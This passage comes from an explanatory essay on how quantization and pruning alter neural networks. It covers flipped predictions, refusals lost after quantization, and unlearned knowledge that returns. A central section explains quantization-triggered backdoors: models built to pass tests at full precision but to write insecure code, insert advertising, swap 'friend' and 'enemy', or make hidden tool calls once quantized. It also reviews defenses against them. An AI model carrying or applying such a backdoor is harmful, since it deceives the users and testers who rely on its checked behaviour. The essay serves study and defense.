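| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
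| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 2,093 | 119 |

Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by four percentage points but changed the most common label for a tenth of the images. The losses were also concentrated in certain classes, and those that did worse than average lost far more than the other affected classes gained.

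The smaller counts are probably due in large part to chance. Rounding to 16 bits hardly alters a network, yet it produced more exemplars than pruning 30% of the weights. Hooker and colleagues trained a separate group of networks for each compression method, so perhaps 2,000 images would get a new most common label if someone just trained another 30 networks. Their significance test has a 5% threshold, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass it by chance. The counts at 70% and 90% pruning are well above both levels.

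The exemplars were hard even for an unpruned network, which labeled 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were exemplars. Fine distinctions, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, were required for 44% of the exemplars and 9% of the other images. Images with several objects made up 59% of the exemplars and 40% of the others. The official label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the exemplars and 9% of the others. Blur and similar defects were about equally common in both groups.

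Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression hurts performance on the "long-tail of less frequent instances", but their human study supports ambiguity as an explanation at least as strongly as rarity. A photograph of a canoe and a paddle isn't especially rare, but it has two defensible labels, and a small change in the network can change which one it predicts.

### Close calls

Compression changes an answer when it shifts the output by more than the answer's margin, its lead over the next best answer. In the toy network with five weights, the only input combination whose answer changed had a sum of 0.01, just above the threshold of zero. Similarly, if a language model gives two options 51% and 49%, the log-odds are 0.04, so an error of 0.1 in the wrong direction reverses its choice. At 99% to 1%, the log-odds are 4.6, and the same error does not change the choice.

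Answers that a model only barely prefers can change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and these changes then cancel in the average. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compares six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy usually changed by 2% or less, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The paper calls it hard to explain why about as many answers become right as become wrong. A simple explanation is that when the margin between a right and a wrong answer is small, a small random shift is about as likely to correct the model's answer as to make it wrong.

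Evidence on social bias fits this explanation. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites Hua and colleagues' study of 50 quantized models, in which uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, although average bias scores changed by only −1.1% to +1.6%. The averages also hid differences of up to 18.6% between demographic groups.

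*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. The median share of questions that switched between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. These figures undercount the disagreements, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't count as a switch.

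Two compressed versions of one model can differ just as much. Singh made 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GPTQ and AWQ and gave both 1,000 grade-school math problems. Their accuracies were 74.28% and 73.70%, but on 17.66% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. This disagreement determines how many problems it takes to show that two accuracies are nearly equal. For a margin m and a disagreement rate p, Singh's formula is

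number of problems = 6.18 p / m².

With p = 0.1766 and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 2,730 problems. The formula assumes that the true accuracies are equal and allows a 20% chance that the test fails to confirm equivalence. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a margin in advance or included the individual answers needed to check the claim.

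### Rare in training

Many close calls occur on common inputs, but other behaviors change because the average gives them little or no weight. This can happen for three reasons, which people often treat as one. An input may be rare in training, such as a question about the head of a small company, but a large enough sample of training data would include questions like it. An input may lie outside training, such as a bracket nested more deeply than any the network has seen, and no sample of training data would include it. Or an input may be common in use but missing from the tests, in which case even a small sample of real requests would include it.

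*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) offers a mechanism for the loss of behavior that is rare in training. The loss curves sharply in a direction if it rises quickly when the weights move that way. Earlier studies had found sharp curvature for individual memorized examples, because a small change to the weights can destroy an exact memory. But when curvature is averaged over many inputs, a method that protects the sharply curved directions loses these memories instead of preserving them.

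Suppose one direction in weight space matters only for reciting a particular passage, which makes up one in 10,000 inputs, while a shared direction matters for every input. Moving the weights a distance t along the passage's direction raises the loss on the passage by 5t². Moving them the same distance along the shared direction raises the loss on every input by 0.5t². The loss on the passage therefore curves ten times as sharply along the passage's direction as along the shared one. Averaged over all inputs, however, the loss rises by only 0.0005t² along the passage's direction, which makes that direction a thousand times flatter than the shared one.

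At t = 1, the average loss rises by 0.0005 nats, which is too little to notice. But if the model had given the passage's next word a probability of 99%, that probability falls to 0.7%. The earlier example of a weight that one input in a thousand uses worked the same way. Different memorized passages also tend to use different directions, so their sharp curves don't add together, whereas a mechanism that many inputs share gets a contribution from all of them.

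Merullo and colleagues estimated average curvature in a language model by computing two tables for each weight matrix from about 20 million tokens of text. The first contains the average product of each pair of inputs to the matrix, like the table GPTQ uses. The second contains the average product of each pair of gradients, which measure how much the loss changes with each output. A direction in weight space combines a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs, and its estimated curvature is the product of the two patterns' average squared strengths.

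They then edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. In the feed-forward parts of three layers, they kept the most sharply curved directions, enough to account for 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. The table shows how much of its original score the edited model kept.

| Task | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
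| Closed-book questions, answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Math, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit removed some types of fact much more than others. The model could still name most countries' largest cities, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues ordered the types of fact by a rough proxy for frequency taken from an earlier model, so the link between rarity and loss is approximate.

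Rarity explains the arithmetic errors less well, since sums are presumably common in training text. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic, or that exact calculation may need directions that are used for little else. Both could be true, because a particular sum can be rare even when arithmetic is common. On a harder set of exam questions, the math score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

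Losing rare behavior can improve a network. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with random labels on a tenth of its training images. The classifier repeated the random label for 81.6% of those images before the edit and 3.5% afterwards. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

These experiments explain pruning better than quantization because they remove directions completely. The edit also didn't quite preserve typical behavior, since it lowered the probability of the correct next token by an average of about 17% on a general text collection. Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by checking how well each choice suppressed recitation, so the large drop in recitation is partly a result of that search. They did not select for the differences among the other tasks, so those differences are stronger evidence for the mechanism.

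### Outside training

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied inputs that the training data could not have contained. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets in which every closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. There were 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. In the test, the models had to predict the type of a closing bracket at least ten positions after its matching opening bracket.

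An attention head finds the partner by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, called a query, with a similar list for each earlier position, called a key. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training sequences to find the main directions along which the second layer's keys and queries varied, and kept only the top four. On new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unseen patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

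The strongest directions seem to encode coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. These features are mostly enough for familiar patterns, but unfamiliar patterns also require finer distinctions that account for little of the variation in the training data. Even with eight directions, the simplified network did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

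A shorter description of a network can also be inaccurate because it does the task better than the network does. In another simplification, which uses no data, Friedman and colleagues replaced a head that spreads its attention over several positions with one that attends only to the highest-scoring position. The simplified network closely matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where the original got about 75% right and the simplified network slightly more. Someone who studied only the simplified network would therefore expect the original to make fewer mistakes than it does.

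Results on computer code were less uniform. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character of Java functions. When they reduced the keys and queries of one attention head at a time, the simplified networks agreed with the originals less on other programming languages than on Java. The worst result came from simplifying a head that appears to copy names from earlier in the function. The simplified network then agreed with the original on 75% of repeated names in Java and as few as 61% in other languages.

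Yet Java functions with deeper nesting than in training showed no such gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. How likely a disagreement is on inputs outside the training data depends on whether handling those inputs requires something that the simplification removed.

These networks were small, and the aim was to understand them, not to reduce their file size. Hooker and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary pruning has a similar effect. Their pruned classifiers lost more accuracy than unpruned ones on artificially corrupted photographs and on a set of unusually difficult natural ones, and the difference grew as pruning increased.

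### Common but untested

Some changes affect common, familiar inputs. *Compress and Compare* (Boggust, Sivaraman et al., 2024) describes a case from earlier interviews with engineers in which quantization made an object detector's output jitter. The team noticed only when it ran the model on a device for a demonstration. Presumably the jitter would have been visible in almost any video, but the team's usual measurements hadn't detected it.

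The choice of test prompts can hide a change in a language model too. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B at full precision with three quantized versions: one at 8 bits, one at 4 bits using AWQ, and one at 4 bits using a simpler method called INT4. Each test used 300 prompts, and another language model judged the answers.

| Test | Full precision | 8-bit | AWQ | INT4 |
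|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.33% | 80.33% | 77.67% | 82.33% |
| Succeeds on real users' requests | 66.00% | 62.67% | 62.33% | 57.67% |
| Complies with deceptive requests | 42.67% | 47.00% | 45.33% | 53.67% |
| Fulfills unsafe requests | 14.67% | 13.33% | 11.00% | 19.00% |

INT4 quantization lowered the model's score by one point on carefully written instructions but by more than eight points on requests from real users. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantization makes vague or subjective requests harder for the model to interpret.

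With 300 prompts, some of these differences could be due to chance. If p and q are the two rates, the standard error of their difference is √(p(1−p)/300 + q(1−q)/300). For deceptive requests this is 4.1 percentage points, so the INT4 model's rise of 11 points is 2.7 standard errors. For unsafe requests it is 3.1 points, so the rise of 4.33 points is 1.4 standard errors. Only the rise in deceptive compliance is clearly more than chance by the usual threshold of about two standard errors.

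The drop on real users' requests is borderline, at 2.1 standard errors. The table contains twelve comparisons with full precision. If they were independent, chance alone would produce at least one difference that large about a third of the time. It would produce at least one as large as the rise in deceptive compliance about 8% of the time.

The calculation also treats the two models' answers as independent, though both models presumably received the same prompts. The number of unsafe requests fulfilled rose from 44 to 57. If fewer than about 40 prompts had different outcomes for the two models, that increase of 13 would exceed two standard errors. We can't tell from the totals how many did.

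A larger comparison in the same paper gives better evidence. The full-precision model complied with 35.92% of 426 prompts from the same collection of unsafe requests, and the INT4 model complied with 44.13%, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Agnihotri and colleagues used a different judge for this comparison, and they say this is why the rates differ from those in the table. They also searched for text to add to requests, and found some that modestly widened the difference between the two versions on new requests.

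Qwen3-1.7B failed in a different way. At INT4, its rate of fulfilling unsafe requests rose from 56.67% to 77.56%, but its share of repetitive, incoherent answers also rose, from 3% to 42%. Its coding score fell from 41% to 9%. Almost any test that required the model to write would have revealed the damage, but multiple-choice tests mostly didn't because they only compare the probabilities of fixed answers.

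### Larger studies of refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and tests of general quality usually contain few such requests. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether stable quality justifies skipping safety tests. The study covered 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Quality was measured by the coherence of the answers and their similarity to reference texts.

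Kadadekar counted a combination as a hidden danger if quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10. Nine combinations met this definition, including seven of the eleven made with AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. With GPTQ, Llama 3.2 1B's quality rose by 8.5 points while its refusals fell by 68. Mistral 7B's quality fell by 0.3 points with GPTQ, and its refusals fell by 12. All nine combinations still met the definition after a second language model relabeled 11,470 answers.

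The number of bits per weight didn't determine the outcome. The audit also covers GGUF, a family of formats popular for running models on personal computers. Among GGUF versions with at least 4 bits per weight, the refusal rate according to the main judge changed by at most 2.73 points. AWQ and GPTQ, which rely on calibration text, did worse. This may be partly because the text contained no harmful requests, but the audit doesn't test this.

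Measurements inside the models didn't explain which ones would fail. Earlier research had linked refusal to a direction in a model's internal numbers. That direction stayed almost the same in every version Kadadekar examined this way, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, even when refusals collapsed. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts absorbed 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this was true in general and didn't distinguish the dangerous versions from the others.

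Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test from 10.67% to 21.00%, while average accuracy on 11 general tasks fell only from 67.8% to 65.3%. Random noise in the weights that lowered general accuracy slightly more, to 64.9%, raised the success rate of harmful requests only to 14.67%. So refusals are somewhat fragile under any disturbance of the weights, but that explains only part of the damage from quantization.

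Other reported losses may have little to do with rounding. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests at full precision and 18.5% after compression to 4 bits with a method called AQLM, while its conversation score fell only from 6.65 to 6.40. But it still complied with 17.1% at 8 bits, where rounding errors should be far smaller. In this experiment, AQLM also retrained the model on a few ordinary conversations, and this retraining is the more likely cause.

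### Studies that find little or no loss

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated answers to 1,067 challenging prompts. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 90.59% of them at full precision and to 90.75% after 4-bit quantization with QUIK, a method that leaves some of the most important weights unrounded. With this many prompts, sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a small loss of safety but not with one of ten points or more.

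A 2-bit version made with the QuIP# method gave safe answers to only 78.81% of prompts. About half of this drop came from unsafe answers, whose share rose from 7.36% to 13.45%. Most of the rest came from gibberish and repetition.

The safest method depended on the model. When Kharinaev and colleagues used a language model as the judge, Llama was safer with QUIK (93.3%) than with AWQ (89.5%), while Mistral 7B was safer with AWQ (83.1%) than with QUIK (76.4%). The difference on Llama appeared only on the harder prompts. On an older, easier set, both methods scored 93.2%.

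Earlier findings are also mixed. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can either strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to refuse, and that moderate 4-bit quantization has sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports similar disagreement among studies and adds that most tested mainly in English. Users often write in other languages, so this is a large gap in the evidence.

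A steady refusal rate can also hide changes in which requests a model refuses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tests models after compressing the keys and values they store while reading, not their weights. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B refused 107 of 320 harmful requests, down from 114 before compression. It complied with 23 requests it had previously refused, so it must have started refusing 16 others. Gemma-2-9B complied with only one request it had previously refused. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B refused more requests overall, 245 instead of 209, but complied with 25 that it had refused at full precision.

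## Can a network pass its tests and change once it is quantized?

The losses of refusal in the studies above were unintended. But someone can also deliberately build a network whose behavior changes when it is quantized, because many different networks round to the same quantized weights.

On a grid with a step of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. Two otherwise identical networks, one with a weight of 0.26 and the other with 0.34 in its place, therefore produce the same quantized file, and nobody can tell from it which network was the original. For two weights, the rounding cell is a square with sides of 0.1, and for billions of weights it is a box with billions of dimensions. Every full-precision network inside the box becomes the same quantized network. Rounding from 16 bits to 4 discards 12 bits per weight, and those bits specify where in the box the original network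 was.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, call the networks in one cell a "quantization behavioral equivalence class". The name is a little misleading, because they prove that members of a class can behave differently. If a weight affects the output for some input, moving that weight within its interval changes the output but not the stored code. The change may be tiny, so the proof doesn't show that networks in the same cell can differ in a way that matters.

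### Small shifts that add up

Large differences are possible because small changes to many weights can add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1. If every original weight is 0.26 and every stored weight is 0.3, the sum changes from 260 to 300, even though each weight moves by only 0.04 and stays in its cell.

Ordinary rounding errors change the sum much less because they partly cancel. If each of the 1,000 shifts were as likely to go up as down, the typical change in the sum would be 0.04 × √1000, or about 1.3. Someone who chooses the position of every weight within its cell can make all the shifts change the sum in the same direction.

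The shifts can also cancel on one kind of input and add up on another. Let the first 500 original weights be 0.26 and the other 500 be 0.34. When all the inputs are on, the original and the rounded network both get a sum of 300. When only the first 500 are on, the original gets 130 and the rounded network gets 150. If the unit outputs "yes" above 140, the two networks give different outputs. A test that always turns on all 1,000 inputs would not detect this difference.

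In practice, cell width varies. Common formats divide the weights into blocks and set the cell width in each block according to its largest weight, so one very large weight widens the cells for every other weight in the block. For the same largest weight, 4-bit cells are about 16 times as wide as 8-bit cells.

### The first demonstration on language models

Researchers had already built image classifiers whose predictions changed after quantization. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, were the first to do the same with language models. They imagine an attacker who uploads a full-precision model to a public site such as Hugging Face. Users download the model, perhaps test it, and quantize it to fit on their own computers. Quantizing the model triggers the change, so the users' requests don't have to contain a special phrase.

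The researchers started with a model that misbehaved and searched its rounding cell for one that behaved well. Every model in the cell becomes the misbehaving one when quantized. A cell may not contain a well-behaved model, so they had to find out by experiment. The table shows some of their results.

| Model and behavior | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b writes secure code | 82.6% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
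| Phi-2 writes secure code | 98.0% | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| Gemma-2b refuses harmless instructions | 0.7% | 25.9% | 30.5% |
| Gemma-2b mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Phi-3-mini mentions McDonald's | 0.3% | 72.3% | 51.2% |

Scores on general benchmarks changed much less. StarCoder-3b solved 23.6% of the programming problems in HumanEval at full precision and 19.8% at 8 bits, while the unmodified model solved 20.2%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed near 25%, but this is weak evidence because guessing among the four options would score the same. Phi-3-mini is a better example. Its MMLU score was 70.6% at full precision and 69.7% at 8 bits, although the 8-bit version mentioned McDonald's in nearly three quarters of its answers.

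The 8-bit results are striking because 8-bit rounding usually changes a model very little. Egashira and colleagues used the same full-precision file for all three target formats, so its weights had to lie in a misbehaving model's cell for each format. In a separate test on StarCoder-1b, they let the weights leave the cell while they removed the bad behavior. The smallest gap in security between the full-precision model and any quantized version had been 53.2 percentage points, and it disappeared. This is good evidence that the effect comes from the cells and not from a general fragility of retrained models.

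Wider intervals also seem to help the attacker. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1b, which makes its intervals almost twice as wide. The largest gap in secure coding was 80 points for Phi-2 and 56 for StarCoder-1b. With only two models, though, other differences between them could explain this.

All of these behaviors can appear on ordinary inputs. Egashira and colleagues counted mentions of McDonald's in the answers to 1,500 ordinary instructions. If the 8-bit Gemma model mentions it in 74.5% of answers, the chance that ten random answers all leave it out is about one in a million. Insecure code is harder to notice because it may still work correctly, and HumanEval checks only whether a program gives the right results.

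### More complicated formats

The 2024 experiments used formats that round every weight to the nearest value on a scaled grid. The GGUF formats choose the scale for each small group of weights by minimizing the rounding error of the whole group, so changing one weight can change how the others round. The exact cell, meaning the set of weights that quantize to the same values, therefore has no simple shape, which might make such an attack impractical.

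*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can make a network change its behavior when quantized without knowing the exact boundaries of the cell, the set of full-precision weights that quantize to the same stored weights. An approximate region that preserved most of the stored weights was enough. Across three models and nine GGUF formats, the gap between full-precision and quantized behavior reached 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserted content and 30.1 for refusals of harmless requests. An attacker could target all nine formats with one full-precision file.

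Kadadekar found that quantizing ordinary models to GGUF formats with at least 4 bits per weight hardly changed how often they refused harmful requests. A format can therefore be safe for models nobody has tampered with and still activate a behavior that someone deliberately built into a model. Attacks have also become more effective. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that let up to 97.69% of harmful requests succeed after quantization.

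### From one quantizer to another

An attacker usually can't know which format a user will choose. Different formats have different cells, so rounding can move the same weight in opposite directions. On a grid with a step of 0.1, the weight 0.26 rounds up to 0.3, but on a grid with a step of 0.08 it rounds down to 0.24. Shifts that add up on one grid may therefore cancel on another.

Dardini and colleagues built translation models that swap "friend" and "enemy" in military messages after quantization. In their main experiment, the full-precision models made no swaps, while the quantized ones swapped up to 85% of the terms. In a second experiment, they designed the effect only for an 8-bit format and then measured how far it carried over to three 4-bit formats.

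| Model | 8 bits (intended) | NF4 | INT4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| M2M100-1.2B | 86.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

All three of the other formats use 4 bits, so the number of bits doesn't determine the result. With NF4, more than half of the effect remained in NLLB and almost none remained in M2M100, so the model matters too. Two other models were built so that 8-bit quantization would shift the political slant of their summaries. That shift disappeared or nearly disappeared in all three 4-bit formats.

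These are single runs on models with about a billion weights, and the military messages were synthetic. The quantized models were also sometimes worse in ways a careful user might notice. In the main experiment, NLLB's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 22.9 to 17.2 with NF4.

In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) studied models that call software tools, and made an unwanted tool call depend on both quantization and a trigger in the input. They chose full-precision weights that stay in the misbehaving model's cell for NF4, FP4 and an 8-bit format at once. At full precision, none of their held-out inputs with the trigger caused the unwanted call. After quantization, the attack's success rate was between 76% and 100% in the most effective format for each model and task.

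Switching to another quantizer is an unreliable defense. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that works across GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF by exploiting unusually large weights. A very large weight makes the quantization step in its block so large that other weights in the block round to zero, and many formats share this weakness.

### Defenses

The most direct defense is to test the quantized model. Egashira and colleagues recommend this to users and to the sites that host models, and Dardini and colleagues say it would have exposed the behavior in all their experiments. But testing works only if it includes requests that elicit the behavior. Measuring MMLU on the quantized Phi-3-mini would have revealed very little, and tool requests without the trigger wouldn't have revealed the behavior that Liu and Yan built.

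Another defense adds a little random noise to the weights before rounding. This makes each weight less accurate, but it should work because the rounding errors no longer all add up in the same direction. For example, suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and the noise is anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05. A weight of 0.26 then rounds to 0.3 with 60% probability and to 0.2 with 40%, so its average stored value is 0.26. A thousand such weights have a stored sum of about 260, give or take 1.5, whereas ordinary rounding always gives 300.

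Egashira and colleagues found that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to Phi-2 raised the rate of secure code at 8 bits from 18.5% to 97.5% without lowering the benchmark scores. A tenth as much noise raised the rate to only 32.6%, while ten times as much raised it to 98.8% but reduced the HumanEval score to 13.8%. The defender needs to find the right amount of noise, possibly without knowing which behavior to test for.

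*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compares several defenses. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded in models built with Song and colleagues' attack.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 14.9% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Quantized, no defense | 88.2% | 91.7% | 91.1% |
| Noise of 0.0001 | 33.1% | 43.3% | 6.7% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
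| FlipGuard | 22.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| QuantGuard | 0.2% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| QVec | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReQOR | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

FlipGuard changes the weights with the largest rounding errors, and QuantGuard uses optimization to set which way each weight rounds. Each left a large gap on at least one model. QVec, from *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), subtracts the shift that quantization causes in the weights. It stopped the attack on all three models but lowered their MMLU scores by 5 to 11 points. The larger amount of noise worked about as well and changed MMLU by less than 3 points.

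ReQOR runs the quantized model on harmless prompts. At each layer, it feeds the same input to the full-precision and the quantized weights and records how their outputs differ. It then stores a correction that restores the full-precision output along the main directions in which they differ. This raised MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.2 points compared with the undefended quantized models. A compact version recovers some of the original function using extra bits, which add about 3.2% to the memory the model needs.

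ReQOR assumes that the full-precision model behaves well, since it copies that model's outputs. It also relies on the harmless prompts as calibration data, so the correction may do less for inputs that use directions the prompts don't. Seo and colleagues report that it still worked against a newer attack based on unusually large weights, where the earlier defenses largely failed.

### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

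A network can also pass its tests and change after quantization when nobody intends to deceive. Developers sometimes want to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as the text of copyrighted books or someone's personal details. Training a new model without it is expensive, so they use "unlearning" methods, which adjust the existing weights until the model no longer reproduces that material. Most of these methods also include a penalty for losing other knowledge.

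In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models after unlearning. With unlearning methods designed to protect other knowledge, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

In one of their tests, a model had learned the Harry Potter novels. The researchers gave it the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the book. The original model scored 99.8, and one of the unlearning methods lowered this to 13.0. Quantizing the unlearned model to 8 bits gave a score of 12.4, but quantizing it to 4 bits gave 75.6. The original model scored 85.3 at 4 bits, so at that precision the unlearned model reproduced the text nearly as closely as the original did.

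Rounding doesn't create this knowledge. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained without the novels scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits. Similarly, *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the score of a model retrained without certain news articles changed by only 0.2 points after 4-bit quantization.

### Why small updates vanish

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the small size of the weight changes. Unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.32 and the grid has a step of 0.1, both values round to 0.3. When this happens to nearly all the weights, the quantized unlearned model is almost the same as the quantized original, which still has the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. An 8-bit grid has much smaller steps,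 so it preserves more of the changes.

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) compared the weights of a 7-billion-weight model before and after unlearning. Unlearning changed the weights by an average of 0.00003, while the step of their 4-bit grid was 0.27, so at least 99.94% of the weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after. Their grid was much coarser than usual because it used one scale for a whole weight matrix or for the whole model.

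However, rounding doesn't always erase small changes. Suppose 1,000 weights are spread evenly across their cells, the step is 0.1, and unlearning raises each weight by 0.01. About 900 stay in their cells. The other 100 cross a boundary, and each of their stored values rises by 0.1. The total change in the stored weights is about 10, the same as before rounding. The same averaging makes noise an effective defense. A 99.94% match between stored weights therefore doesn't prove that the update has vanished, since the other 0.06% of 7 billion weights is about 4 million, and each of those changed by a whole step.

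In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) make this argument and then look for what prevents the averaging. They found an earlier rounding step in the unlearning software. Several popular programs, including the one that Zhang and colleagues used, store the weights in BF16 during training. Near a weight of 0.01, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. A typical training step in these programs changes a weight by about 0.00001, which is less than half that distance, so the weight rounds back to its old value after every step, however long training lasts.

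BF16 numbers are closer together near zero. Around 0.003, they are about 0.000015 apart, so a step of 0.00001 is enough to move a weight to the next one. In the software for two widely used unlearning benchmarks, 83% to 95% of the weights never changed. Mishra and Mehreen had also found that 83% of their weights were exactly the same after unlearning. In the main experiment by Yuan and Yuan, about 99% of the weights that did change had started within 0.004 of zero.

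These weights are spread very unevenly across their cells. A coarse 4-bit format rounds nearly all of them to zero, or to a tiny value next to it, both before and after unlearning. Few cross a rounding boundary that matters, so most of the update is lost.

To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only the training software's rounding method, making it stochastic. A value one-fifth of the way from one BF16 number to the next then rounds up a fifth of the time and down otherwise, so small steps accumulate on average. The share of weights that changed rose from 17% to 92%. The score for reciting the targeted text, measured after quantization to FP4, fell from 30.2 to 0.09.

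Both models in that comparison had gone well beyond what unlearning required, so the researchers also compared models from earlier in training that still reproduced a little of the text. Quantization raised the score by 24.9 points for the model trained with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 points for the one trained with stochastic rounding. This is strong evidence that rounding during training causes much of the recovery. It isn't the only cause, since stochastic rounding also made the updates larger. Yuan and Yuan conclude that both the size and the location of the changes matter.

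The two teams got different results with GPTQ and AWQ. Zhang and colleagues found that both restored about as much knowledge as simple rounding. Yuan and Yuan found almost no recovery of the exact text when these methods set a separate scale for each group of 128 weights, but a clear recovery when GPTQ used one scale for a whole row of a matrix. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how many weights shared a scale, which may explain the difference. Yuan and Yuan compared group sizes using a single training run. In that comparison, a separate test of whether the model had seen the text began to shift at smaller group sizes than the recitation score did.

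### Unlearning that survives 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues suggest making larger changes to the parts of the network most involved in the targeted knowledge and leaving the rest alone. In the Harry Potter test, this kept the recitation score near 16 at full precision and at 4 bits. But the method is sensitive to its settings and can damage the model. Combined with another unlearning method, it lowered the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

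Two methods follow the same idea. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates larger updates in selected layers so that more weights cross the boundaries of their 4-bit cells. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) puts the changes into low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product modifies a large one.

Mishra and Mehreen tried to enforce a minimum difference between the outputs of the original and unlearned models on the targeted text. They argue that a large enough difference in outputs requires weight changes large enough to survive rounding. The sum of 1,000 weights is a counterexample, because shifting each weight by 0.04 changed the output by 40 without changing any stored weight.

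Their results don't support the argument either. They conclude that the method preserves unlearning at 4 bits, but on news articles the recitation score at 4 bits was 24.4 without the method and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, depending on the settings. The score was higher with the method in nine of the ten settings.

Stochastic rounding removes a known fault, but it can also make a model lose knowledge it should keep. In the comparison of models from earlier in training, those with stochastic rounding kept slightly less of this knowledge, scoring 36.0 against 39.5. With some unlearning methods, the loss was much greater unless the researchers also adjusted the learning rate. Yuan and Yuan recommend first checking how many weights unlearning has changed. In some of their models, including one with 27 billion weights, so few had changed that unlearning barely worked even before quantization.

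### What the stored weights describe

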